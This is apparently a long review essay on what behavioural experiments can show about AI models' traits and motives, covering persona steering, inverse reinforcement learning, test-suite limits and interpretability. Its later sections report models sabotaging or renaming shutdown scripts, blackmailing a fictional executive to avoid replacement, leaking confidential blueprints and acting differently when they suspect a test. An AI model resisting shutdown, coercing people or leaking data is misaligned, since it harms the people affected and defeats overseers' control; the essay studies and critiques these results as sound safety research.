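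Calling these traits natural overstates the evidence that they are stable. A trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points, so it will count as natural even if it would be easy to remove. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically push the models away from their defaults, which would have better tested how firmly training had fixed those defaults. They also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so some of the responses it scored were its own.

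One result shows that a tendency can be present in a model that hardly ever displays it. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the "evil" responses researchers needed to calculate a vector, so they calculated one from a modified version that would write them and added it to the original model. At the most effective setting, the original model scored an average of 62 out of 100 for evil, although individual scores varied widely. In some cases it still refused because it noted partway through its written reasoning that the content was becoming harmful.

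### Self-descriptions and wording

If models had broad personalities like people's, a questionnaire might be a cheap way to predict what they do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this with 11 models and four tasks, which measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They used two questionnaires. One covered the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists use most often, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other asked about the specific behaviour, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. Each model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. For three of the tasks, the correlations between answers and behaviour were:

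| Task | Questions about the specific behaviour |
|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 |

The best correlations for the Big Five on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. On the implicit bias task, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers, with a correlation of −0.59.

The specific questions may have worked partly because the model's answers were still in the conversation when it did the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but survived for honesty and implicit bias. The models' implicit bias was also almost perfectly repeatable across conversations, while their honesty was partly repeatable and their sycophancy not at all. By the standards of consistency and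 stability, implicit bias may be a trait of these models, but "sycophantic" describes how they acted in one conversation.

Song and colleagues also asked 14 of their models to describe how they usually work. The models picked their own most common behaviour on 51% of the 23 aspects, compared with 33% for random answers. So a model that says it asks about missing information may not do so.

None of this proves that models lack traits. Self-descriptions can be wrong about traits that exist, and even in people the Big Five rarely correlate above about 0.2 with a specific behaviour. The more direct evidence against stable traits is that small changes in wording or setting easily alter what a model does. *Personas Are Not People* describes an experiment in which agents with the same personality prompt expressed it differently in four kinds of conversation. The one-line addition that made Fable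 5.2 cheat less often is another example.

### Functional states without character

Some philosophers think character requires more than a stable tendency. In Aristotle's ethics, two people may return a lost wallet, one after struggling with temptation and the other without wanting to keep it. Both do the right thing, but only the second has the virtue. Zare (2026) applies this distinction to language models in *Functional Emotion Without Character*.

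Zare accepts that models have something like emotions in a limited, functional sense. Researchers found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent concepts such as fear. Changing the strength of such patterns altered how often the model exploited flaws in its scoring, used blackmail or flattered users, so they affect its behaviour whether or not it feels anything.

Zare argues that character also requires three things that current models lack. A system must have something at stake, meaning that some of its internal conditions affect whether it can keep operating. For example, a robot stops when its battery is empty, whereas a model can ignore text saying that its battery is low. The system also needs a continuous history, in which past events change how it responds instead of being stored as notes for it to look up. Finally, it needs a lasting model of itself that links this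 history to its values. Zare acknowledges having argued for these conditions without proving them.

Even if Zare is right, a model can have traits without having character. A glass is fragile without having a history or a model of itself, and the assistant that gave bad advice after insults could have a lasting tendency without either. Zare also treats researchers' ability to adjust a model's persona as a sign that the persona is a setting and not a commitment. That inference is doubtful, because alcohol can make a cautious person reckless for an evening even if caution is part of their character.

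Zare's proposed test would be useful to people on either side. Researchers would push a model away from its usual responses for some time, stop, and see whether it returned to them in situations that did not repeat the original prompt. They would do the same with a second system that behaved identically in ordinary tests but for a different reason, such as an instruction in its prompt. If both returned equally well, the test would not have distinguished a disposition from compliance. A return would also not show that the disposition was good, because a model trained on the sabotage stories might return just as reliably to giving harmful advice when insulted.

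## Inferring causes from behaviour: what observation alone cannot settle

An observer who sees the parcel robot take the long corridor can't tell why it did so. Any of four conditions would be enough: a penalty of 20 for arriving after six minutes, a sensor report of a blockage, a locked door, or a rule that no more than 10% of trips may take longer than six minutes. For each of these, an engineer could make a single change that would send the robot back to the short corridor:

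| Reason for taking the long corridor | Change that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Penalty for lateness | Set the penalty to zero |
| Report of a blockage | Disconnect the sensor, so that the robot's belief returns to 30% |
| Locked door | Unlock the door |
| Limit on late trips | Raise the limit from 10% to 30% |

Such a change to one condition, with the rest held fixed, is an intervention. If only one of the four reasons applies, the other three interventions make no difference. But if the door is locked and the robot also has the penalty, neither unlocking the door nor removing the penalty will alter its route on its own. An engineer who tried each change separately would wrongly rule out both reasons. A robot that still went the long way after all four changes were made together might have learned the habit in training.

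Often an observer can't make any changes and has only a record of what the system did.

### From actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Under any such reward function, the action the agent takes in each state must be worth at least as much as every alternative, counting later rewards. Many different reward functions usually satisfy these inequalities.

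For example, suppose an observer knows that the robot minimises expected time plus a penalty L for arriving after six minutes, but doesn't know the size of L. The long corridor is optimal whenever L is at least 2, so the robot's route doesn't show whether L is 2, 20 or 2,000.

Some of the ambiguity would remain however long the observer watched. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with the same reward in every state has no reason to prefer any action, so a constant reward fits every policy. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, also does not change the agent's decisions. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states chooses exactly as it would with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as a difference of units.

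Control theorists met the same problem earlier. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether somebody who observes an optimal controller can recover the weights in its quadratic cost. Since the robot arm's gain K depends only on the ratio of its weights on distance and effort, that ratio is all an observer can recover:

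q/r = K²/(1 − K)

An arm that covers half the remaining distance at each step has a ratio of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. But the formula gives the same ratio if an engineer set the gain to 0.5 without writing down a cost function.

Reward shaping creates a less obvious ambiguity. Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn, for example when it gets closer to its destination. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that never changes which policies are optimal. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for every move from s to s′ they add

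γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, a point halfway to the office has a potential of 10, and the loading bay and the office have potentials of 0. Moving from the bay to the halfway point then earns a bonus of 9, and leaving that point costs 10. Since the cost comes one step later, it counts as 9 and cancels the bonus, whether the robot goes on to the office or back to the bay.

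If designers gave the bonus of 9 but left out the penalty for leaving, the robot might do best by driving back and forth forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known faults in shaping to bonuses that lack the required form. They also prove that, apart from rescaling, only changes of that form are safe in every environment.

A robot with the halfway bonus and one without it can therefore follow the same optimal policy. Even watching them learn may not reveal which has the bonus. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with suitably different value estimates. For a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two learners apart by their behaviour.

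### Watching the same agent in several environments

An observer can resolve some ambiguity by watching the agent in other settings. Suppose engineers move the robot with the penalty of 20 between buildings and give it the rate p at which the short corridor is blocked in each one. The short corridor then costs 2 + 8p + Lp, and the long one costs 5.

| Blockage rate | Route | What an observer can infer about L |
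|---|---|---|
| 30% | Long | At least 2 |
| 15% | Long | At least 12 |
| 10% | Short | At most 22 |

Amin and Singh prove more generally that an observer who can choose how actions lead from one state to another can recover any non-constant reward function, apart from its units, from a small number of experiments.

The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally, and the calculation in the table assumes that the robot has a penalty. A robot that has no penalty, but obeys the 10% limit and takes the same route on every trip, would make the same choices in all three buildings as a robot with a penalty. An observer would then calculate a penalty of between 12 and 22 when the robot has none. To expose the mistake, engineers could set the blockage rate to 12% and slow the long corridor to 5.8 minutes, which is still within the deadline. A robot with such a penalty should take the short corridor,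 where its average time plus penalty would be between 4.4 and 5.6, compared with 5.8 for the long one. The robot with the limit would take the long corridor, because the short one would make it late on 12% of trips.

An observer can also be wrong about which actions are available. Somebody who doesn't know that the short corridor is locked would infer that the robot has a penalty of at least 2 when it has none. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites research showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic for the inference.

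Agents that choose partly at random can reveal more than agents that always take the best action. In the model that Cao and colleagues use, an agent takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. For the two corridors, this means

value of long − value of short = λ ln(P(long)/P(short))

where λ measures how random the agent is. If λ is 1, a robot that takes the long corridor on 73% of trips values it about 1 unit more than the short one. A robot that never chose at random would show only which corridor it valued more. But the observer has to know λ, because if it were 2, the same 73% would imply a difference of 2 units.

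These values combine immediate and later rewards, and the observer still has to separate them. For example, a robot that often drives to its charger may receive a reward for charging, or only for the deliveries that a full battery makes possible. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 40 numbers. The policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 10 of the reward numbers undetermined.

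Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. For example, an agent that ignored the future entirely would keep charging only if charging itself earned a reward. Comparing discount factors works only if the observer knows both and the reward function stays the same throughout.

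Observers rarely know this much about people. Most methods assume that a person discounts future rewards by the same factor at each step and is indifferent to risk, but behavioural research suggests that both assumptions are often false. Skalse and Abate report that wrong assumptions about behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, though one empirical study found that the errors shrank as the assumptions improved.

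### Separating goals from mistakes

All of these methods assume something about how well the agent pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only this policy, p(R).

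Suppose a robot always takes whichever corridor is faster on average. It may have the goal of arriving quickly and a planner that picks the best route for that goal, or the goal of arriving slowly and a planner that picks the worst route for that goal. Both combinations produce the same choice in every building, so watching the robot in more buildings can't show which combination it has.

Most people would reject the second explanation as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this objection by measuring the complexity of a reward and planner pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program. They also construct pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person. In one, the reward is always zero and the planner follows the observed policy whatever the reward. In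 another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward. The programs for these pairs contain little more than a description of the policy.

A reasonable account of somebody's goals must also describe their mistakes in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such an account is more complex than the absurd ones, though they don't prove it. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply these. In their view, people often agree about what somebody else wants because they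 share such assumptions.

One objection is that a person's goals and biases may be complicated and still provide the shortest description of what the person does, because every rival explanation has to reproduce the same complicated behaviour. The argument also seems to prove too much, because it would apply to physics, where one could replace laws and initial conditions with a list of everything that ever happens and a law that the events on the list occur. This objection is fairly strong against the absurd pairs but weaker against the reversed pair, which is about the same length as the true pair, however long that is.

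How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. An engineer who only needs to know where the parcel robot will go can use either pair. But an assistant that mistook its user's goals for their opposites would work to bring about what the user wanted to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and can therefore predict its actions. According to a follow-up post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, the purpose of attributing preferences in this way is to satisfy them, not to make better predictions.

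Real observers have usually seen only part of a policy, which gives them another reason to prefer ordinary explanations. They can use "it wants to arrive quickly" to predict what the robot will do in a new building, but they can't predict anything from "it gets a reward for doing whatever its policy prescribes" until somebody has observed the policy there.

Researchers can also learn about an agent's mistakes from tasks whose goals they already know. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah et al., 2019) describes training a model of the agent's planning on such tasks, then using it to infer the rewards in other tasks. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that this approach has significant practical difficulties. The approach also depends on the agent making the same kinds of mistake in both sets of tasks.

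### Predicting choices under new conditions

Even if observers know an agent's goal and know that it pursues the goal well, they may not be able to predict what it will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each one works for its present patients, who fall into five equally common groups. Two of these groups have good blood pressure. The AI's developers then consider using it for patients who take a second drug, which gives everybody good blood pressure. Two different models of cause and effect fit all the data so far:

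| | Success with treatment A | Success with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The models can disagree because nobody has seen what happens to the other three groups when their blood pressure improves. An AI that had learned the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients, while one that had learned the second would choose A. An observer cannot tell from an AI's record which model it has learned.

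Bellot and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out a choice in advance. Roughly, a choice is easier to rule out if the new condition was already common in the data. In the example, the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The paper also proves that behaviour alone can't establish whether an AI believes its decisions are harmful or unfair.

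### What passing a test suite proves

Edward Moore showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine with finitely many internal states unless there is a limit on how many it may have. Suppose a tester watches a robot deliver 1,000 parcels correctly. Another robot could do the same while counting its trips, then drop the 1,001st parcel. A longer test would expose that robot but not one that counts further. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, but a large part of them can still be identified.

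A limit on the number of states helps because a machine needs about 1,000 states to count to 1,000. Chow and Vasilevskii's W-method uses such a limit to build a test suite from a specification. The tests bring the machine to each state in the specification, try every input there, and then apply further inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has reached. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if a machine passes and has no more states than the specification, it will give the correct outputs for every series of inputs.

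Allowing for extra states quickly makes the suite enormous. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows at worst in proportion to n²k^(e+1), where n is the number of states in the specification, k the number of inputs and e the number of extra states. For a specification with 10 states and 5 inputs, the formula gives these figures:

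| Extra states allowed | n²k^(e+1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 2,500 |
| 5 | About 1.6 million |
| 10 | About 4.9 billion |

Ten bits of memory are enough to count to 1,000, so a very small addition to a robot's program could put it far beyond any limit that testers could feasibly use. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that a realistic upper limit is hard to estimate. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) states that the machine must not change during the experiment. Passing the tests therefore shows that the machine is correct only if these assumptions hold, and they cannot be met for an agent with a large memory.

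A record of 1,000 deliveries without a dropped parcel supports a weaker conclusion: it is good evidence that the robot's failure rate is low. A robot that drops 0.3% of its parcels at random has only about a 5% chance of delivering 1,000 without dropping any. This calculation assumes that later trips are like the tested ones, which is false for the robot that counts its trips and for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

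### Evidence from inside the system

An engineer who could read the robot's memory might find the trip counter without waiting for the 1,001st trip. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein see a similar advantage with language models. Quoted in Friedman and Duede (2026), *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they say that behavioural evidence is more limited for these models than for people, but that "we have perfect internal access" to them. Bellot and colleagues also take the limits they prove as a reason to study the world models that AI systems learn.

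Friedman and Duede reply that claims about a system's internal states need behavioural evidence too. They use the distinction between believing something and accepting it, where accepting means treating it as true when acting. An electrician may treat every cable as live while believing that most of them are not. Beliefs should follow the evidence, but acceptance can also depend on the stakes. A probe that detects "the corridor is blocked" in a system's internal activity might have detected either a belief or something the system only accepts, since both could guide its actions.

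To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. With the parcel robot, they could raise the penalty for lateness without changing the evidence about blockages. If an internal number they had labelled "belief in a blockage" then rose from 30% to 60%, the label would be wrong or at least incomplete.

Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from internal measurements before. One probe seemed to detect whether a language model represented a statement as true, but it failed on statements containing a negation. Later probes did better, but researchers still disagree about whether any of them detect something that should be called belief.

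Friedman and Duede also describe research on weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, they tried signals that covered only a small area and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

These examples show that researchers need evidence from behaviour to interpret what they find inside a system, but they do not show that such evidence is sufficient. Friedman and Duede accept that a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. They recommend testing a hypothesis with "severe" tests, which the system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. No behavioural test can be severe in this sense if a rival hypothesis predicts the same behaviour in every condition the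 testers can create. For the robot that counts its trips, reading its memory is the better method.

Sometimes testing under different conditions makes it unnecessary to examine a system's internal workings. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe research on simulated walking robots in which a simple controller that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned controllers on standard tests. When noise was added to the sensors, the learned controllers performed much worse and the simple one kept working, a difference the standard tests had not shown. Cherep and colleagues regard behavioural and internal evidence as complementary, with behavioural tests finding a pattern and internal study explaining how the system produces it.

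An engineer can also test several possible causes in one experiment. Suppose the parcel robot's memory contains the number 20 with the label "late penalty". The engineer changes it to zero, leaves the door unlocked and the sensor disconnected, and sends the robot out again. If the robot still takes the long corridor, the program may no longer use that number, or another cause may be enough to keep the robot on that route.

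## Experiments that change the conditions around language models

Researchers can often change one condition around a language model by editing a sentence in its prompt, and they can run the model hundreds of times with each version. This makes interventions like the ones that would explain the parcel robot's choice of corridor unusually easy to do on language models. Since 2025, several teams have used this method to find out why models sometimes resist shutdown or act against the people they work for.

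### Shutdown before the work is finished

In a test by the AI safety group Palisade Research, a model works through maths problems. Partway through, it learns that asking for the next one will shut down the machine it runs on. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. According to Palisade's 2025 report *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted.

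Later that year, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind built its own version to find out whether models were trying to survive. The instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep requesting problems until it received the word "Done", then submit all its answers. After its third request, it learned that the next one would trigger the shutdown, so obeying meant never submitting anything. The team counted an episode as compliance only if the model's very next action was to request another problem. It ran each version 1,000 times:

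| Advance instructions about shutdown | When the shutdown comes | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | During the task | 7% |
| Allow it if a shutdown message appears | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing it takes precedence over all other instructions | During the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | During the task | 100% |
| None | After the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

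The 7% is less alarming than it sounds, because in most of the other episodes the model did things like submitting its answers early, saving its results or reading the scripts. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, which may be why it recorded full compliance from Gemini 2.5 Pro after an instruction to allow shutdown, while DeepMind recorded 84%. Some of the remaining 16% were more serious, with the model trying to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run.

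The last row is the most informative because the original instructions stay the same and only the timing of the shutdown changes, yet the resistance disappears. A strong drive to survive should still have had some effect, because a shutdown after the answers are submitted is just as final. The model's written reasoning also fits a conflict between two instructions, because whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least keep its progress.

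The third row is harder to interpret because its instructions differed in two ways. They gave shutdown priority, and they also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clarifying how to comply rather than from giving shutdown priority.

Gemini also often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without advance instructions (about 307 of 930) and in 89% of those where it had been told to allow shutdown (about 142 of 160). The instruction thus removed nearly all the non-compliance in which the model didn't voice this suspicion, from about 623 episodes to 18, but only about half of the rest. One reader still found the resistance odd, because somebody who agrees to let go of their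 pen during a maths quiz doesn't usually hide it. A team member replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that the announcement is part of the game.

The team repeated the last three versions with o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and both models complied every time. (No failures in 500 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.)

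Other attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well. Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when in the user's message, although one might expect the reverse. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) highlights Grok 4, which still avoided shutdown 67% of the time when told to allow it even if this interfered with the task, and 2% of the time when told that allowing it should take priority over literally anything else. The same paper suggests that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

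When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they were also less effective than the team's wording. The team took this as further support for its view, because behaviour that varies so much with wording is poor evidence of a strong and robust drive. That seems right about a strong drive, but ambiguity is a weak explanation for the last 2% in Grok 4. The team accepted that there could be a mild preference for survival in this environment that nobody could measure.

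### Whether protecting a task is reassuring

The DeepMind team concluded that its results suggested accidents caused by unclear instructions more than models pursuing their own agenda. One critic objected that protecting an assigned task is the behaviour to worry about, because a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths is already reasoning as instrumental convergence predicts. The critic argued that an explicit instruction outweighs this reasoning without removing it, so a developer would need a separate instruction for every harmful shortcut, and nobody can list them all. The critic also expected such reasoning to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

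A member of the team replied by distinguishing a goal a model receives in one session from a goal it carries from session to session. If developers can set the goal each time, they can also set limits, such as requiring the model never to do anything its creators would disapprove of if they were fully informed. The critic answered that a model could work out afresh in each session that staying on is useful, without carrying anything over, and the danger would be about the same.

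Much of this disagreement is about whether a general instruction can replace a specific one. Another reader asked whether telling the model that its real goal was to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. The team member thought it wouldn't, because in such a strange situation the model doesn't know what the user intends and may decide that the real test is to find the script and disable it. This concession supports the critic somewhat, since people's intentions are also unclear in ordinary work.

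A comment on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggests that the resistance is a tendency left over from training. After reinforcement learning, reasoning models may keep acting as if a hidden program were about to score them. If so, a prompt that described suitable scoring rules should prevent the resistance. DeepMind's results fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if the models were simply obeying the clearest instruction.

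### Twelve factors varied at random

All of these results come from one scenario. Summerfield and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on scheming relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to models too readily, and lacked a strong theory. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to improve on this work in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). They registered their research questions in advance and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments.

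In each environment, the model could engage in "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning an action that violates norms or people's intentions. In one, an assistant chose which workplace messages to show a chief executive, and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter could hide a security alert about AI. The researchers used "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because the behaviour was often fairly mild and had several possible explanations.

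They varied twelve factors in these environments. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that breaks rules as a means to its goals:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions not to act in ways people would disapprove of |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
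| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Label for its written reasoning |

For each run, the researchers set every factor at random and independently of the others. A goal conflict was therefore no more likely to appear alongside a threat than without one, which made the effects easier to separate. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability P of an unsanctioned action as

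P = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the baseline for a particular model in a particular environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor's current setting. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

P/(1 − P) = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Raising one c by 0.405 multiplies the odds by e^0.405, or 1.5, whatever the other factors are. This multiplier is called an odds ratio. Suppose the assistant suppresses the message in 10% of runs when its goals match the company's, and a goal conflict has an odds ratio of 1.5:

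Odds without the conflict: 0.1/0.9 = 0.111

Odds with the conflict: 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.167

Probability with the conflict: 0.167/1.167 = 14.3%

The same odds ratio would raise a rate from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to about 93%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer the odds ratio to a difference in percentages because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%. The first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.2.

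### Goals mattered more than results

Järviniemi and colleagues found that strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour. The strategic share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. To calculate it, they measured how much better the regression fitted the data with the strategic factors alone (A), the non-strategic factors alone (B) and all twelve factors (C). The strategic share is (A − B + C)/2C, which splits any overlap between the two groups equally. If A were 60, B 50 and C 100, the overlap would be 10 and the strategic share would be 110/200, or 55%.

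The near-equal split means less than it appears to, because a different choice of factors might have produced a different split, as UK AISI's summary of the work, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, points out. The results for single factors are more useful. Stating a goal and introducing a goal conflict each had an odds ratio of roughly 1.5. When either had a large effect on a particular model in a particular environment, the effect was the expected increase in unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases, which is unlikely to be a quirk of one model or prompt. Threats had less consistent effects. Telling models to consult people, or not to act in ways people would disapprove of, also had large effects, although these instructions do not change what the model could gain.

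Whether the unsanctioned action would work had little effect on the models' behaviour. This fits poorly with the view that the models were choosing means to an end. A robot that pushes crates only to clear its route has no reason to push one it can't move. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models responded more to the prominent features of a story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that the prompts often discussed conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, while the clues about whether an action would work were subtler, so the models may have missed those clues.

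More capable models were not clearly more or less strategic overall, though they were somewhat more sensitive to goal conflicts. This sensitivity was especially high in the Claude 4.5 models, and the transcripts suggest a harmless reason for some of it. In one environment, an employee asked the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counted as unsanctioned. When there was a goal conflict, these models often asked the employee for clarification first. The delay could do harm, but many human assistants would do the same. These models also often wrote that they might be in a test, so all of their results are harder to apply to ordinary use.

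### Circular analysis

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. Most research on misaligned behaviour uses a similar approach. This approach is fine for showing that a safeguard can fail, but it can lead to a mistake called circular analysis when researchers go on to explain the behaviour they searched for.

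Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not anything threatens it. A researcher writes 40 versions of a story in which the model faces replacement, and runs each version 20 times. There is a 96% chance that at least one version will produce three or more bad runs, a rate of 15% or higher. The researcher keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again. The rate falls back towards 5%, so the threat seems to have tripled it, but the rate would have fallen in the same way if the researcher had rerun the story unchanged.

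More runs of the chosen version would expose that error, but they would not show whether the search had found wording that makes this model misbehave for reasons unrelated to survival. If it had, removing the threat could reduce the misbehaviour simply because it changed the wording, as any other edit might.

To reduce these problems, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They kept revisions that raised the average rate, and did not tune the scenarios to the combination they expected to be worst. This makes comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the environments are still not typical, because the researchers designed them to produce behaviour that is otherwise rare.

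The rate at which a model interferes with its own shutdown shows little by itself. A high rate could come from a general tendency towards self-preservation, or from a prompt that somebody refined until it produced interference, as they might have done for any other behaviour. A low rate could mean that the model has little tendency to preserve itself, or that it tends to avoid interfering with procedures people have set up. In the second case, it might still protect itself from a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. To tell these explanations apart, a tester can compare how often the model interferes when this could save it and when it couldn't. A model that tends to preserve itself should interfere more often when this could save it, whatever its overall rate.

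### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports some of the best-known experiments of this kind. In them, 16 models each played Alex, an AI that oversees email at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive named Kyle plans to replace Alex that afternoon and that he is having an affair. In the main version, the system prompt also tells Alex to serve American interests, a goal the company is about to abandon. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement.

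The researchers then removed the goal and the conflict. In this version the new system has the same priorities as Alex, and the only reason for the change is better performance. The percentages of runs that included blackmail were:

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
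| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |

No model blackmailed anybody when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Under the threat alone, 12 of the 16 models did so at least once in 100 runs. DeepMind's explanation for shutdown resistance, that the model is protecting a task it has been given, does not obviously cover these cases. For GPT-4.1, however, the conflict seems to have been necessary. Under the same threat, one model blackmailed in 86% of runs and another in none, so the models must also have differed in their tendency to respond to it with blackmail.

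A goal conflict without a threat could also be enough to make models leak information. In a second scenario, emails guaranteed that Alex would stay in place, and a rival company that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential blueprints. All 16 models leaked them in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. Leaking would not have increased Alex's influence at the company, so self-preservation is an unlikely motive.

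Circular analysis is a reasonable concern here because Anthropic repeatedly revised its prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, and removed the alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. Luck cannot explain a fall from 86% to zero over 100 runs, and nobody tuned the prompts to the other companies' models. But the prompts may still have worked by suggesting a plot in which the affair was there to be used. The researchers acknowledge that placing it right beside the threat may have made blackmail unusually salient.

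The "threat alone" version may not have been free of goals either. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation result depended on one line of the system prompt, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. If so, the researchers had removed the specific goal but still strongly hinted that Alex should protect whatever goals it had. One response to the test noted that this dependence is not very reassuring, because many prompts in real use will be badly thought out.

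In their written reasoning, some models argued that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system had the same priorities, and some declared self-preservation critical. Anthropic suspects that the behaviour came from a combination of a desire for survival, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. When its researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the scenario was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

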